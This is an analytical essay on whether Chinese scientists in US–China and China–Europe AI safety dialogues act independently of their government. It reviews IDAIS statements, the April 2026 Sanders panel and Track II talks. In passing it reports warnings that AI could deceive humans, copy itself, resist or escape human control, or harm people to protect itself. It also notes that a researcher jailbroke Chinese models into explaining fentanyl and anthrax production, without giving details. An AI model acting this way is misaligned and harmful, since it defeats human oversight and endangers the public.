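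The red lines go much further than that clause of official policy, but not much further than the work of China's technical committees. TC260, which writes cybersecurity standards under the internet regulator, told companies in 2024 to be careful with models that could deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves. That September it published a draft AI Safety Governance Framework. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) quotes a passage in which the committee does not rule out that AI could acquire resources, reproduce itself and compete with humans for control.

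TC260 published the framework on 9 September, the day after the Venice meeting ended. The scientists there had signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which expresses the same fears but proposes much stricter remedies. Before releasing a very capable model, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States would fund research into ways of checking developers' claims and eventually each other's, perhaps through mechanisms built into AI chips. The 2023 initiative supports talks on an international institution for AI, but contains nothing about states checking each other's claims.

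At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In *Forum*, a collection of comments by Webster, Loke and other specialists, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou write that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as unprecedented, and that Xi did not specify which risks he meant. Helen Toner of Georgetown University notes that Xinhua's account does not mention large language models or superintelligence.

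The scientists in Venice called AI *safety* a "global public good". Xi used a similar phrase for AI itself, in a passage about spreading the technology to poorer countries. Scott Singer, in the same collection, argues that Xi borrowed the phrase from the Venice statement, but the match is looser than that.

Three months after the study session, the scientists in Shanghai were far more specific than Xi. They wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". The day after they finished, the World AI Conference, also in Shanghai, released the Global AI Governance Action Plan. The plan, which is on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Global AI Governance Action Plan*, 2025), opens by repeating Xi's words about unprecedented risks. Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions includes shared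 testing platforms and safety guidelines for open-source communities, but no red lines. Concordia AI also points out that the conference issued the plan, not the central government. Two employees of CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed the scientists' statement, so the government probably didn't object strongly to its contents.

In London in 2026, the scientists turned to more immediate dangers, predicting that people with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wrote that governments and developers should agree on thresholds for testing and delayed release, and put them in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Delaying release matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and they can't be recalled afterwards.

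That July the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) mentioned similar threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair asked leading AI companies to proceed "with prudence" and add guardrails, but the statement contained no legal threshold for release. In his speech to the conference, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. By then Chinese participants who warned about loss of control were saying much the same as Xi, but that doesn't mean he got the idea from them.

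A Chinese scientific association also issued an initiative on AI in April 2026, in wording much closer to the government's. According to China Daily, it calls for respect for countries' different social systems and development paths and for AI to remain under human control, but the risks it highlights include privacy leaks and false information. Chinese scientists know how to write a politically safe official text when they want to, and the London statement reads quite differently.

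The signatories did not tone the statements down for Chinese readers either. In the English text from Ditchley, AI "may" pose an existential risk, but the Chinese text uses "will" (将). The only notable softening is elsewhere in that text, where AI that could "disempower existing institutions" becomes AI that could weaken existing social mechanisms. Tsinghua University published the London statement in both languages on its website, with the legal compact, the limits on open models and the warning about loss of control all intact. The translation changes trillions of dollars to hundreds of billions, and millions of lives to tens of millions, but that looks like a mistake rather than censorship.

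### What the statements leave out

The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London statements never mention the United Nations, whose central role in AI governance China's government regularly promotes. A delegate with instructions would probably have tried to include it. The statements also omit the 2023 initiative's complaints about technological monopolies and exclusive groups of countries. The Chinese scientists may have asked for such language and the Western scientists refused, but the Chinese scientists signed anyway. This is some of the better textual evidence against the view that they act as government spokesmen.

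Military AI also gets little attention. The red lines on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction contain no exception for armies, but none of these four statements deals with autonomous weapons or battlefield decisions. Fu and her colleagues at Tsinghua have discussed military AI with Brookings since 2019, and Beijing has a public position on it, so the subject is not forbidden. When China and the United States both declined to join a declaration on military AI, China called on countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and keep weapons under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. IDAIS probably leaves the subject out because other dialogues cover it.

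A government could use AI to censor or watch its citizens without crossing any of the five red lines, and the London statement is about misuse by people outside government. But the Western signatories, who had no party committee to fear, also left out censorship and domestic surveillance, and a meeting about catastrophic risks can reasonably do so.

Removed passages are better evidence of what people in China cannot say. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years. Of the 61, 85% took no position on the essay they described. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays. That included 60% of those about *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race between the two countries, and 18%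 of those about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". The study attributes most such changes to self-censorship, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some Chinese sources do discuss the passages about China. Some of those omissions may instead reflect what readers find interesting. Journalists and bloggers are not dialogue participants, but the pattern fits the semi-autonomous position, in which people can write freely about AI destroying humanity but leave out the party as a possible culprit.

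The clearest case of a participant repeating the official line concerns open source. At a panel in Paris in February 2025, Fu argued against Bengio that open models are safer because more people can find and fix their faults. Bengio replied that criminals can misuse them too, though he accepted that outsiders could spot problems more easily in an open model. Fu's argument is respectable and shared by many Western researchers, but it also suited Beijing. Alex Colville of the China Media Project writes that open source has been a key part of China's technology strategy since 2021, and that Xi's promises to other countries now make a reversal impossible.

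On this subject, the computer scientists Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin have differed from Fu, the retired diplomat, by signing statements at Ditchley and later in London that lean towards the opposite view. But Fu herself had signed the Beijing statement, which would give governments the means to restrict the distribution of dangerous models.

### Warnings about extinction and a call for a ban

Some participants go further on their own than in the joint statements. In 2024 Yao warned an audience inside China that humanity could be "eliminated". According to MIRI, he said in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and has said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026 he told the American senator Bernie Sanders that he had similar doubts about controlling superintelligence.

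In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements by experts and officials in both countries. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then added terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" as they found them. They gave priority to officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. They found that experts in both countries worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. The Chinese material also contained rules, with no American counterpart, against content that "violates core Socialist values".

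Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their study shows that such concerns existed in China by 2024, but not how common they were. They describe their method as subjective and call the Chinese scholars concerned about existential risk an influential minority.

The strongest test of whether Chinese participants' public positions differ from official policy came in October 2025. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed a call from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely.

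None of the official texts in the table contains such a ban. Nine months later, the World AI Conference statement still contained only a request for companies to be prudent, and Xi asked for monitoring and emergency response. Johanna Costigan, in Webster and Loke's collection, thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support artificial general intelligence as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms, a position that a ban would contradict.

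This departure from official policy is hard to explain if Yao and Zhang speak for the state. They could still be spokesmen if the departure did Beijing little harm. Kristy Loke, in the same collection, argues that China thinks it can win its competition with the United States by putting AI to use, without racing to build artificial general intelligence. If so, a ban would mainly slow down American companies, and Beijing might be happy to see Chinese scientists endorse it. But in that case, some official would probably have taken up the idea, or at least praised it.

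The sanctioned-channel position is easier to defend. Yao and Zhang still travelled to London six months after signing, and Tsinghua advertised their part in that meeting, so the authorities evidently tolerated the signatures. They may have found them useful, or thought a ban too unlikely to be worth a quarrel with someone as eminent as Yao.

### What "safety" means

Colville also has a more basic objection to comparing texts: the same words can mean different things. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and he argues in a 2025 article for the China Media Project that the party-state puts political security first. Western researchers had been encouraged by an AI safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Three months later, China's internet regulator released standards that listed 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at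 the top. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least monthly. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards.

Colville also asked three of the resulting chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the red lines in Beijing a year earlier.

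This is a good reason to be careful with official promises of "safe" AI. It is a weaker objection to the scientists' statements, because the scientists explain what they mean. The five red lines are specific behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission, and none concerns socialist values.

Support for state control of information can coexist with fear of losing control of AI. The 2024 framework from TC260 covers both threats to "ideological security" and the possibility that AI could try to seize control from humans. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2020 warning by Fang Binxing that AI systems might harm people to protect themselves. Fang is widely known as the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system.

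Colville accepts that some Chinese scientists may be sincere. In a later article for the China Media Project, he argues that their government may not share their priorities and that they may be unable to change its mind. Using a simple trick that OpenAI had blocked long before, he got DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax. He also quotes an expert commentary, published with a newer official safety framework, which said the framework would help "gain international trust" so that Chinese AI could expand abroad. This quotation is evidence about the government's motives. Yao could be sincere about the risk of extinction even if officials valued his reputation because it helped sell Chinese software.

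## The dispute over the April 2026 Capitol Hill panel

On the evening of 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the US Capitol about whether AI could destroy humanity. Two of his guests were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined by video from China. The event streamed live and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse* reports that most of the people in the room were congressional staff and progressive activists.

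Sanders had proposed a federal ban on new AI data centres in March, so his opponents were already watching him on the subject. Many of them attacked the panel before it took place, so they were objecting to who was invited, not to anything said there.

### The objections

Some critics said that the guests were agents of the Chinese state. Others said that foreigners shouldn't shape American rules, or that cooperating with China on AI was unwise regardless of who did it. Only the first claim concerns the guests' independence, but several critics didn't distinguish it from the others.

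Fox News called Xue and Zeng "Chinese AI governance officials", and a Townhall headline, *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026), made them sound even more senior. Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* described them as "two CCP-backed academics" and added that Tsinghua does research for China's military. We can infer little about Xue, a professor of public policy, from Tsinghua's military research, and MIT also does plenty of military research for the United States.

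Both men's places on the science ministry's expert committee matter more. Fox News also quotes one of them (apparently Zeng, though it muddles the names) as telling TIME magazine that he was "highly involved in policymaking through national governance committees". Someone who helps to make a policy has a reason to defend it abroad. But advising a government is different from taking instructions from it, and Fox News offers no evidence that either man did so. Sanders also disclosed both men's committee posts when he introduced them, along with Zeng's place on a United Nations advisory board and Xue's fellowship at Brookings.

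Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, objected to the guests' nationality. In a post before the event, quoted by Responsible Statecraft, he criticised the senator for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He wrote that the danger lay in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". This objection would apply equally to an academic from any other foreign country, even one who had no contact with officials. At the event, neither Xue nor Zeng recommended any change to American law, but Tegmark said that AI companies should have to meet safety standards before selling a product, as sandwich shops and drug companies do.

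Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but thought them overstated. He said that Americans shouldn't "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" to discuss them. That objection applies to the panel only if Xue and Zeng count as the party. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, made the same assumption. He complained that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up, and had kept its founders from leaving the country during the review. He wrote that Sanders wanted to give "them" a seat at the table, grouping the government that blocked the deal with two professors who had no obvious connection to it.

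Senator Dave McCormick's objection to the panel didn't depend on that assumption. In a Fox interview, he called Sanders's approach "crazy" because of China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft. The Washington Post also attacked cooperation itself, in an editorial headed "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous". According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, the editorial called Xue and Zeng "academics" and said that they "made the case for involving the United Nations to create guardrails". The Pekingnology article also has a full transcript of the event.

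Xue listed the UN's scientific panel and its planned dialogue among international efforts that were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". A Chinese diplomat could have used that complaint to ask for a stronger UN, but Xue didn't. Zeng mentioned the UN only to recall his own briefing to the Security Council.

Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, made the harshest remarks. Crooks and Liars (2026), a left-wing blog, quotes him as saying that Sanders "embraces Chinese communism" and "is a threat to national security". The quoted remarks don't mention the Chinese guests.

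Sanders replied to his critics on the day of the event. If Trump could sit down with Xi, he told reporters, then "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China". He added that competition did not rule out cooperation on safety, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). The comparison with Trump is a good answer to people who oppose cooperation, and an awkward one for Bessent, who serves in Trump's cabinet, but it does not address the charge that the guests were state agents. Everyone who meets Xi knows he speaks for a government, while Sanders's audience had to wonder whose views Xue and Zeng were giving.

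By the Trump–Xi summit in mid-May, Bessent had himself named "runaway AI" as one of two AI risks that needed the leaders' attention, according to QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). So he apparently didn't mind Americans discussing the subject with China, as long as they spoke for the administration.

### Xue Lan's answers

Sanders asked Xue what China was doing to regulate AI, and Xue gave a favourable account. He said China was balancing innovation and safety in an "agile" way, with regulators who act quickly, accept that a rule may have holes and fix them later. He added that they work with companies instead of playing cat and mouse, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. He then went through the principles that he and Zeng had helped to write, the laws on data and cybersecurity, the measures on generative AI and the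 companies' voluntary commitments.

Xue's answer is what a spokesman for Beijing would say, but it is also what a professor would say about his own work, and Xue had spent years on the committee that wrote the principles. He recommended light penalties and cooperation with companies, which is closer to what the American AI industry wants than to a ban on data centres. That fits less well with the fear, implicit in much of the criticism, that Beijing was using the panel to persuade Americans to restrict their own industry.

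He ended by conceding that the Chinese system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". Under the strictest version of the spokesman position, he would not have said even that. But the concession was very small, since he named no weakness, and a competent spokesman admits to a few unnamed faults to sound fair.

He had also probably decided on the concession beforehand. Two weeks later his own institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, published what it called a transcript of his exchange with Sanders, in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The text still includes the "weaknesses and problems", but much of the wording differs from what Xue said at the panel. It also includes a question that Sanders never asked, about geopolitical rivalry as "the big elephant in the room". It reads like a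 script that Xue wrote in advance for questions he had been told to expect.

At the live event, Sanders was about to turn back to Krueger and Tegmark when Zeng interrupted to say that Xue wanted to add something. Xue then gave most of his prepared answer to the missing question. He had evidently come determined to make certain points, which is consistent with the spokesman position but is also how academics behave on panels. Bringing notes is sensible for anyone answering a senator in a second language on camera, and the script does not show whether anyone in government read it beforehand.

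In these prepared remarks, Xue called the idea of an AI race between the United States and China an "inaccurate narrative". He argued that companies from other countries might overtake both, so the real contest is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. The argument is weak, since the two countries can be racing each other even if a third may eventually overtake them. His position also set him apart from the two Western panellists, who assumed there was a race and said that it could end in catastrophe.

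This fits the spokesman position better than anything else Xue said, because Washington has less reason to restrict China's access to technology if there is no race. A semi-autonomous expert might say it too, because a scholar who wants the two countries to cooperate on safety has to persuade Americans to stop thinking only about winning. Xue acknowledged "geopolitical rivalry" and proposed "safe zones" where both sides could work on safety standards and protocols despite it. The panel would have been a convenient way for Beijing to test American interest in such talks shortly before a summit, but Sanders convened it, so its timing is poor evidence of a Chinese plan.

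Xue never said that AI might wipe out humanity. Broadband Breakfast reports that all four panellists agreed such warnings were not overstated, but in the transcript Sanders asked Xue about international cooperation instead. The only prospect Xue called "frightening" was a world in which a few countries and companies own the most powerful AI and everyone else has nothing. This concern is close to official Chinese policy, which promises to spread the technology to poorer countries.

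He has signed IDAIS statements containing much stronger warnings, so he may have chosen to be cautious at the Capitol because of the occasion. His caution also fits the expectation that a policy scholar will be more careful in public than a computer scientist.

### Zeng Yi's answers

Zeng was much less careful. Asked whether the warnings of extinction were exaggerated, he said that there was still no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. He said that he, Xue and Tegmark had all supported the superintelligence statement of October 2025, which he summed up as "we should stop superintelligence". This goes well beyond any official Chinese text, and he said it publicly to American congressional staff. The view that he was a spokesman for Beijing is consistent with this only if Beijing wanted him to say it.

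The Washington Free Beacon argued that Beijing was encouraging American movements to restrain their own AI industry. On that view, a Chinese scientist who warns Americans about AI is more useful to Beijing than one who reassures them. The sanctioned-channel position allows for a similar possibility, that Zeng believes what he says and officials let him say it because it might slow the Americans down.

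Zeng passed up his next big opportunity to frighten people, which is hard to reconcile with that theory. Sanders read out Zeng's remark that a future superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants, and asked what he had meant. Krueger had just said that humans regularly wipe out other species, and that machines smarter than us would most likely do the same to us. "I respectfully disagree with David about the potential negative future," Zeng said. He argued that people could learn to treat animals better and then teach AI to be "super altruistic", so that humans, animals and AI could live together. He said he was not against powerful AI, only against the way people design it now, and he drew on Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher who died in 1529, to explain the moral problem.

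If Zeng had been instructed to alarm Americans, he would have agreed with Krueger. Instead he gave a long, odd answer that was evidently his own, which fits the semi-autonomous position well. But he was disagreeing with a Western colleague about the distant future, which did him no harm in Beijing. His answer is evidence that he thinks for himself, but it gives almost no indication of whether he could contradict his government.

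The same applies to his claim that it may never be possible to prove an AI system completely safe. He based it on the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which show that no general method can answer every mathematical question. The inference is loose, because researchers can still prove things about a particular program even if no method works for every program. But no ministry needed him to make this argument, and scientists speaking for themselves sometimes overreach.

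Towards the end, Zeng called for scientists to keep "a very independent role" and "tell the truth to the world". He seems to have meant independence from commercial interests rather than from the party. In the sentence before, he contrasted speaking from science with speaking "from the perspective of benefit", and he had earlier criticised companies for persuading people that AI could be conscious. The remark doesn't show that Zeng himself is independent, since a spokesman would also claim to be.

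Earlier in the same answer, Zeng had returned, unprompted, to a question Sanders had asked Xue about children. He called it "a great opportunity" to introduce new rules from ten Chinese ministries on AI systems that imitate people, which are meant to keep children from forming close attachments to such systems. He thus promoted a government policy and praised independent science within a couple of minutes. Promoting the policy fits the spokesman position, but Zeng may also think the rules are good. Tegmark, whom nobody suspects of working for the Cyberspace Administration of China, said just as much about chatbots that harm children.

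### What nobody asked

The transcript counts against the idea that Beijing gave the two men a single message. Zeng wanted to stop superintelligence for now and talked about altruistic machines, while Xue talked about institutions and never mentioned superintelligence. A state could give two delegates different messages, but Zeng's would have been a strange one for Beijing to choose.

The event is much less useful for distinguishing the semi-autonomous position from the sanctioned channel. Xue's institute publicised it as a "joint warning" by American and Chinese scholars in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), and he evidently didn't expect trouble over it at home. If Tsinghua has a rule like the one Peking University announced in 2020, he would have needed approval even to join by video. But we still wouldn't know why officials gave that approval,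 or what they would have done if he had said something else.

A live broadcast is also a bad place to look for candour, since officials in Beijing could be watching. A damaging admission would have been strong evidence of independence, but its absence means little because Sanders never asked for one. In his opening speech, he warned that AI in America could read every email and undermine elections. Nobody asked Xue or Zeng about censorship, surveillance or military AI in China, or whether Chinese regulators should stop a company such as DeepSeek from releasing a model that independent scientists thought dangerous. That last question would have been much harder than any Zeng was asked, but it would have been fair, since he had just said that he wanted scientists to tell the truth and governments to act on it.

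## What participants report from closed meetings

Chinese scholars who hold back on a live broadcast may say more in closed meetings. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West. But outsiders know little about these meetings beyond what participants choose to tell them, and most participants who discuss the meetings also want the dialogues to continue.

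Guest and colleagues advise organisers to use the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. They expect people to speak more freely under it, but accept that it can reduce accountability. Under the rule, outsiders also can't learn whether a particular scientist says things in private that they would never say in public, which is the information that would help most in judging independence. The rule offers little protection from the state, since Guest and colleagues doubt organisers could keep attendees' names from governments.

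Some dialogues publish a little more. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists both delegations at a meeting in Beijing and their points of agreement, but the discussion was off the record, so readers can't find out who objected to what.

Guest and colleagues also recommend inviting people who will "engage constructively". This is sensible, but it excludes anyone likely to lecture rather than discuss, so the Chinese participants whom Westerners meet are probably more open than average. People who find a dialogue pointless also tend to stop attending, and journalists rarely interview them about it.

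### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings–Tsinghua talks are the best documented, because participants from both sides have described them under their own names. In the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao Qian said that Brookings approached Fu Ying to ask for a dialogue between the two countries after a session on AI at a forum Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (2024), Xiao and Zhu credit Fu and John Allen with starting the project. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps pay for it, traced it to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader", whom he did not name. If Xiao is right that the Americans asked first, Beijing did not create this channel, though it must at least have tolerated it.

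Xiao, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass all have a stake in the dialogue, so they are unlikely to call it a waste of time. Xiao helps to run the Chinese side, and in a September 2026 article on the website of CISS, her centre at Tsinghua, she urged both governments to move quickly on their official talks. Edelman and Hass, who speak for the American side, have spent seven years on the dialogue.

Participants are therefore more believable when they admit problems with the talks than when they praise them. Xiao told the webinar that tension between the countries had limited progress, and that talks became harder whenever new sanctions came out. On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Hass said that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, while others brought sudden jumps in progress.

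On CISS's own website, Xiao and Zhu write that CISS and Brookings both invited official observers to the dialogue, sent summary reports to government departments and kept their governments informed of progress. This confirms the sanctioned-channel position's prediction that what scholars learn abroad will reach officials, though Brookings reported to its government too. With observers invited, a Chinese participant who wanted to say something unwelcome in Beijing might have had to say it in front of an official.

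The two teams had trouble with each other's vocabulary, so they set up a terminology group. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. By April 2024 the experts had agreed on 25 AI terms, according to Xiao and Zhu, and they published a glossary that August. They still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

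Xiao and Zhu do not explain which side held which view. A landmine, for example, is autonomous in a sense because it explodes without anyone deciding that it should, but it is hardly intelligent. Software that picks out tanks in a photograph for a human gunner is intelligent but not autonomous. An agreement to limit autonomous weapons would cover different weapons depending on how negotiators defined them, so either country's military might have views on the definition. Academics could also disagree about definitions without any government influence.

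Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the terminology group in 2023, said that its members tried to understand why they defined terms such as "meaningful human control" differently. This suggests that they didn't come only to deliver a message, but it doesn't prove that anyone is independent, because governments did the same kind of work to produce the nuclear glossary.

Other methods were meant to get people away from their prepared positions. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue while at Brookings, thought these were among the most useful exercises. Each team could see that the other understood the dangers, which weakened the argument for rushing out military systems on the assumption that the other side would be careless anyway.

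Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the dialogue to get participants, in her words, "out of our scripts". Sometimes Americans and Chinese played on the same team, dealing with an accident that either country's weapons could have caused. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and she said the differences between their proposals revealed what each feared most. Her remark about scripts is evidence that prepared talking points were a problem, but by "our" she seems to have meant both sides.

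The webinar also suggested what Chinese participants avoid. Hass read out a journalist's question about how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, and invited anyone to answer. Nobody spoke until Schneider said "Crickets" and answered it herself. She said that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published policies on military AI but the Americans were still waiting for similar statements from China. Hass then moved on, so the three Chinese panellists had little time to reply. But the question was also riskier for them than for an American, who could have summarised a published policy, because they would have had to guess at an unpublished one or reveal it.

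Meserole and Xiao said at the webinar that the experts had come to trust each other. On the podcast eighteen months later, Edelman described a dialogue in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". The accounts are compatible because he was talking about the two governments. His main example of a shared interest was keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Under all three positions, Chinese participants would be expected to agree with him, so such subjects are a poor test of independence.

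### Thailand and the China–Europe talks

Americans in another series, which took up AI around 2018, have been blunter. Two of them spoke to DefenseScoop for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* shortly before a meeting in May 2024. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other was an anonymous former senior official. Both were defending the talks against critics, and their stories come from earlier meetings.

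According to the former official, the Chinese participants wanted to start with broad principles. The Americans responded with a role-play in which one imaginary country's weapon hits another's aircraft and kills the pilot. The first country blames its algorithm, but nobody believes this explanation because the country can't show that it had tested the weapon properly. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who then agreed to discuss details such as test standards and how to investigate accidents.

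This account flatters the American team, but if it is accurate, the Chinese participants may have had some freedom in what they discussed. Strict instructions would have required them to stick to principles, or at least go home and ask before discussing anything else. The official does not say whether the change took an afternoon or several meetings, which would help show how much freedom they had.

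The same source recalled an argument about acceptable error rates. In a supposedly unofficial dialogue, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75%. The Americans asked whether he accepted a 25% risk of an accident, and he asked in reply what the harm would be: "One dead American?" The source thought he might have been joking. A ministry probably didn't write that line for him, so at least some of the conversation was unscripted. But speaking without a script doesn't make an official independent of his government, and the story comes from only one anonymous American.

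Shanahan said that the Chinese team and its counterpart had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing, as Meserole also found.

CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) covers four meetings in 2024 and 2025, which CISS hosted with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. The experts worked through cases such as an AI system that mistakes a civilian ship for a military one. The summary mentions that China and Europe have different priorities but doesn't specify the differences, and it doesn't attribute opinions to individuals.

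Both hosts earn at least part of their living from dialogue, and their first recommendation is to hold more of it. Their second is to invite people from defence and foreign policy institutions as observers, so they see official attention as an advantage. According to the document, CISS also does research commissioned by the foreign, science and finance ministries. Its scholars therefore have a reason not to embarrass those ministries, even if nobody instructs them.

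### Computer scientists and policy scholars

In *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026), a participant in several unofficial exchanges who writes the newsletter Geopolitechs describes intense debates between people who mean different things by "AI safety". The Americans worry mainly about catastrophe and loss of control, while Chinese policymakers and people from industry are more concerned with American chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright.

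Some Chinese experts ask why the United States leads the discussion of AI safety when it has no federal AI law. The Americans reply that state laws and consumer protection rules already apply. Others in China suspect that Washington proposes limits when its technological lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. Some fear that joint testing of AI models would be a way to spy on Chinese companies. The participants plainly disagree, though the writer enjoys these exchanges and may make them sound friendlier than they are.

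The Chinese experts' complaints resemble their government's. At the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs, the Chinese side mostly criticised American restrictions on China's AI sector. The resemblance fits the view that the experts act as government spokesmen, but chip restrictions also harm the companies and laboratories they work with, so they would have reason to complain without being told to.

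IDAIS meetings sound quite different. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the one in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" on safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK. One explanation is that computer scientists have more freedom than policy scholars, or more interest in the technical problem. Another is that IDAIS invites people who already worry about catastrophe and are therefore likely to agree. The accounts are consistent with both explanations, and no one seems to have asked both groups the same questions in private.

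The Geneva talks offer a further clue. Geopolitechs reports that some Americans complained afterwards that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials, who did not seriously discuss the risks of the most advanced AI. If Beijing regarded scientists like Andrew Yao as its voice on those risks, this was an obvious occasion to use them. (Governments do usually send officials to official talks, so the clue is a modest one.)

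Policy scholars don't always agree with each other either. At the Brookings webinar, Hass observed that the Chinese team seemed more sceptical than the Americans about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Dong Ting attributed the gap partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition that treats knowledge as something people build through experience. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist, insisted that he was not representing China, and said that current methods would not lead to AGI. Xiao then pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly believed AGI was coming, and called the debate in China "very fierce".

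Dong spoke for a national tradition, Lu gave a personal view, and Xiao spoke for a divided profession. They had evidently not agreed on a position beforehand. But the government had no known official forecast for them to contradict, so their disagreement is evidence of independent belief and little evidence of how freely they can speak.

### Officials at the Beijing meeting

The best evidence for the sanctioned-channel position is the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement by FAR.AI, the scientists agreed on their red lines on the first day, and the senior officials who heard them on the second day "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The discussion that day also covered existential risks, and the chief executives present included Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

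The meeting's partner in Beijing was the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues count among the leading developers of advanced AI. The academy helped host foreign scientists, and officials heard their conclusions within a day. A government that wanted to learn what foreign experts think, and to let them know it was interested, would set up a channel roughly like this.

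But the Chinese scientists may also have used the officials at the same meeting. A semi-autonomous expert who wants the government to take a danger seriously has few better ways to do it than bringing Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most famous computer scientists in the world, to explain it in person. If so, the foreigners lent their reputations to a Chinese lobbying effort.

The announcement is harder to reconcile with the view that the Chinese signatories were speaking for their government. If they had been acting on instructions, their superiors would not have needed a presentation of what they had just signed. The officials could have approved a draft in advance and heard the presentation anyway, but the announcement doesn't mention an advance draft.

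The word "enthusiasm" also comes from the organisers. In 2024 the Safe AI Forum was still a project of FAR.AI, and both had an interest in showing donors and future participants that powerful people were listening. The announcement does not quote the officials or name them or their ministries. Officials are generally polite to famous visitors. They may also have liked the red lines because a party that values control would not want AI that deceives its operators or copies itself without permission. Their opinion of the proposal to shut countries out of global markets for failing an audit would be more informative.

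To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know who asked for the meeting, what the officials wanted to know, and whether anyone contacted the scientists afterwards. If Beijing wanted the channel for its own purposes, the officials should have asked questions as well as given compliments.

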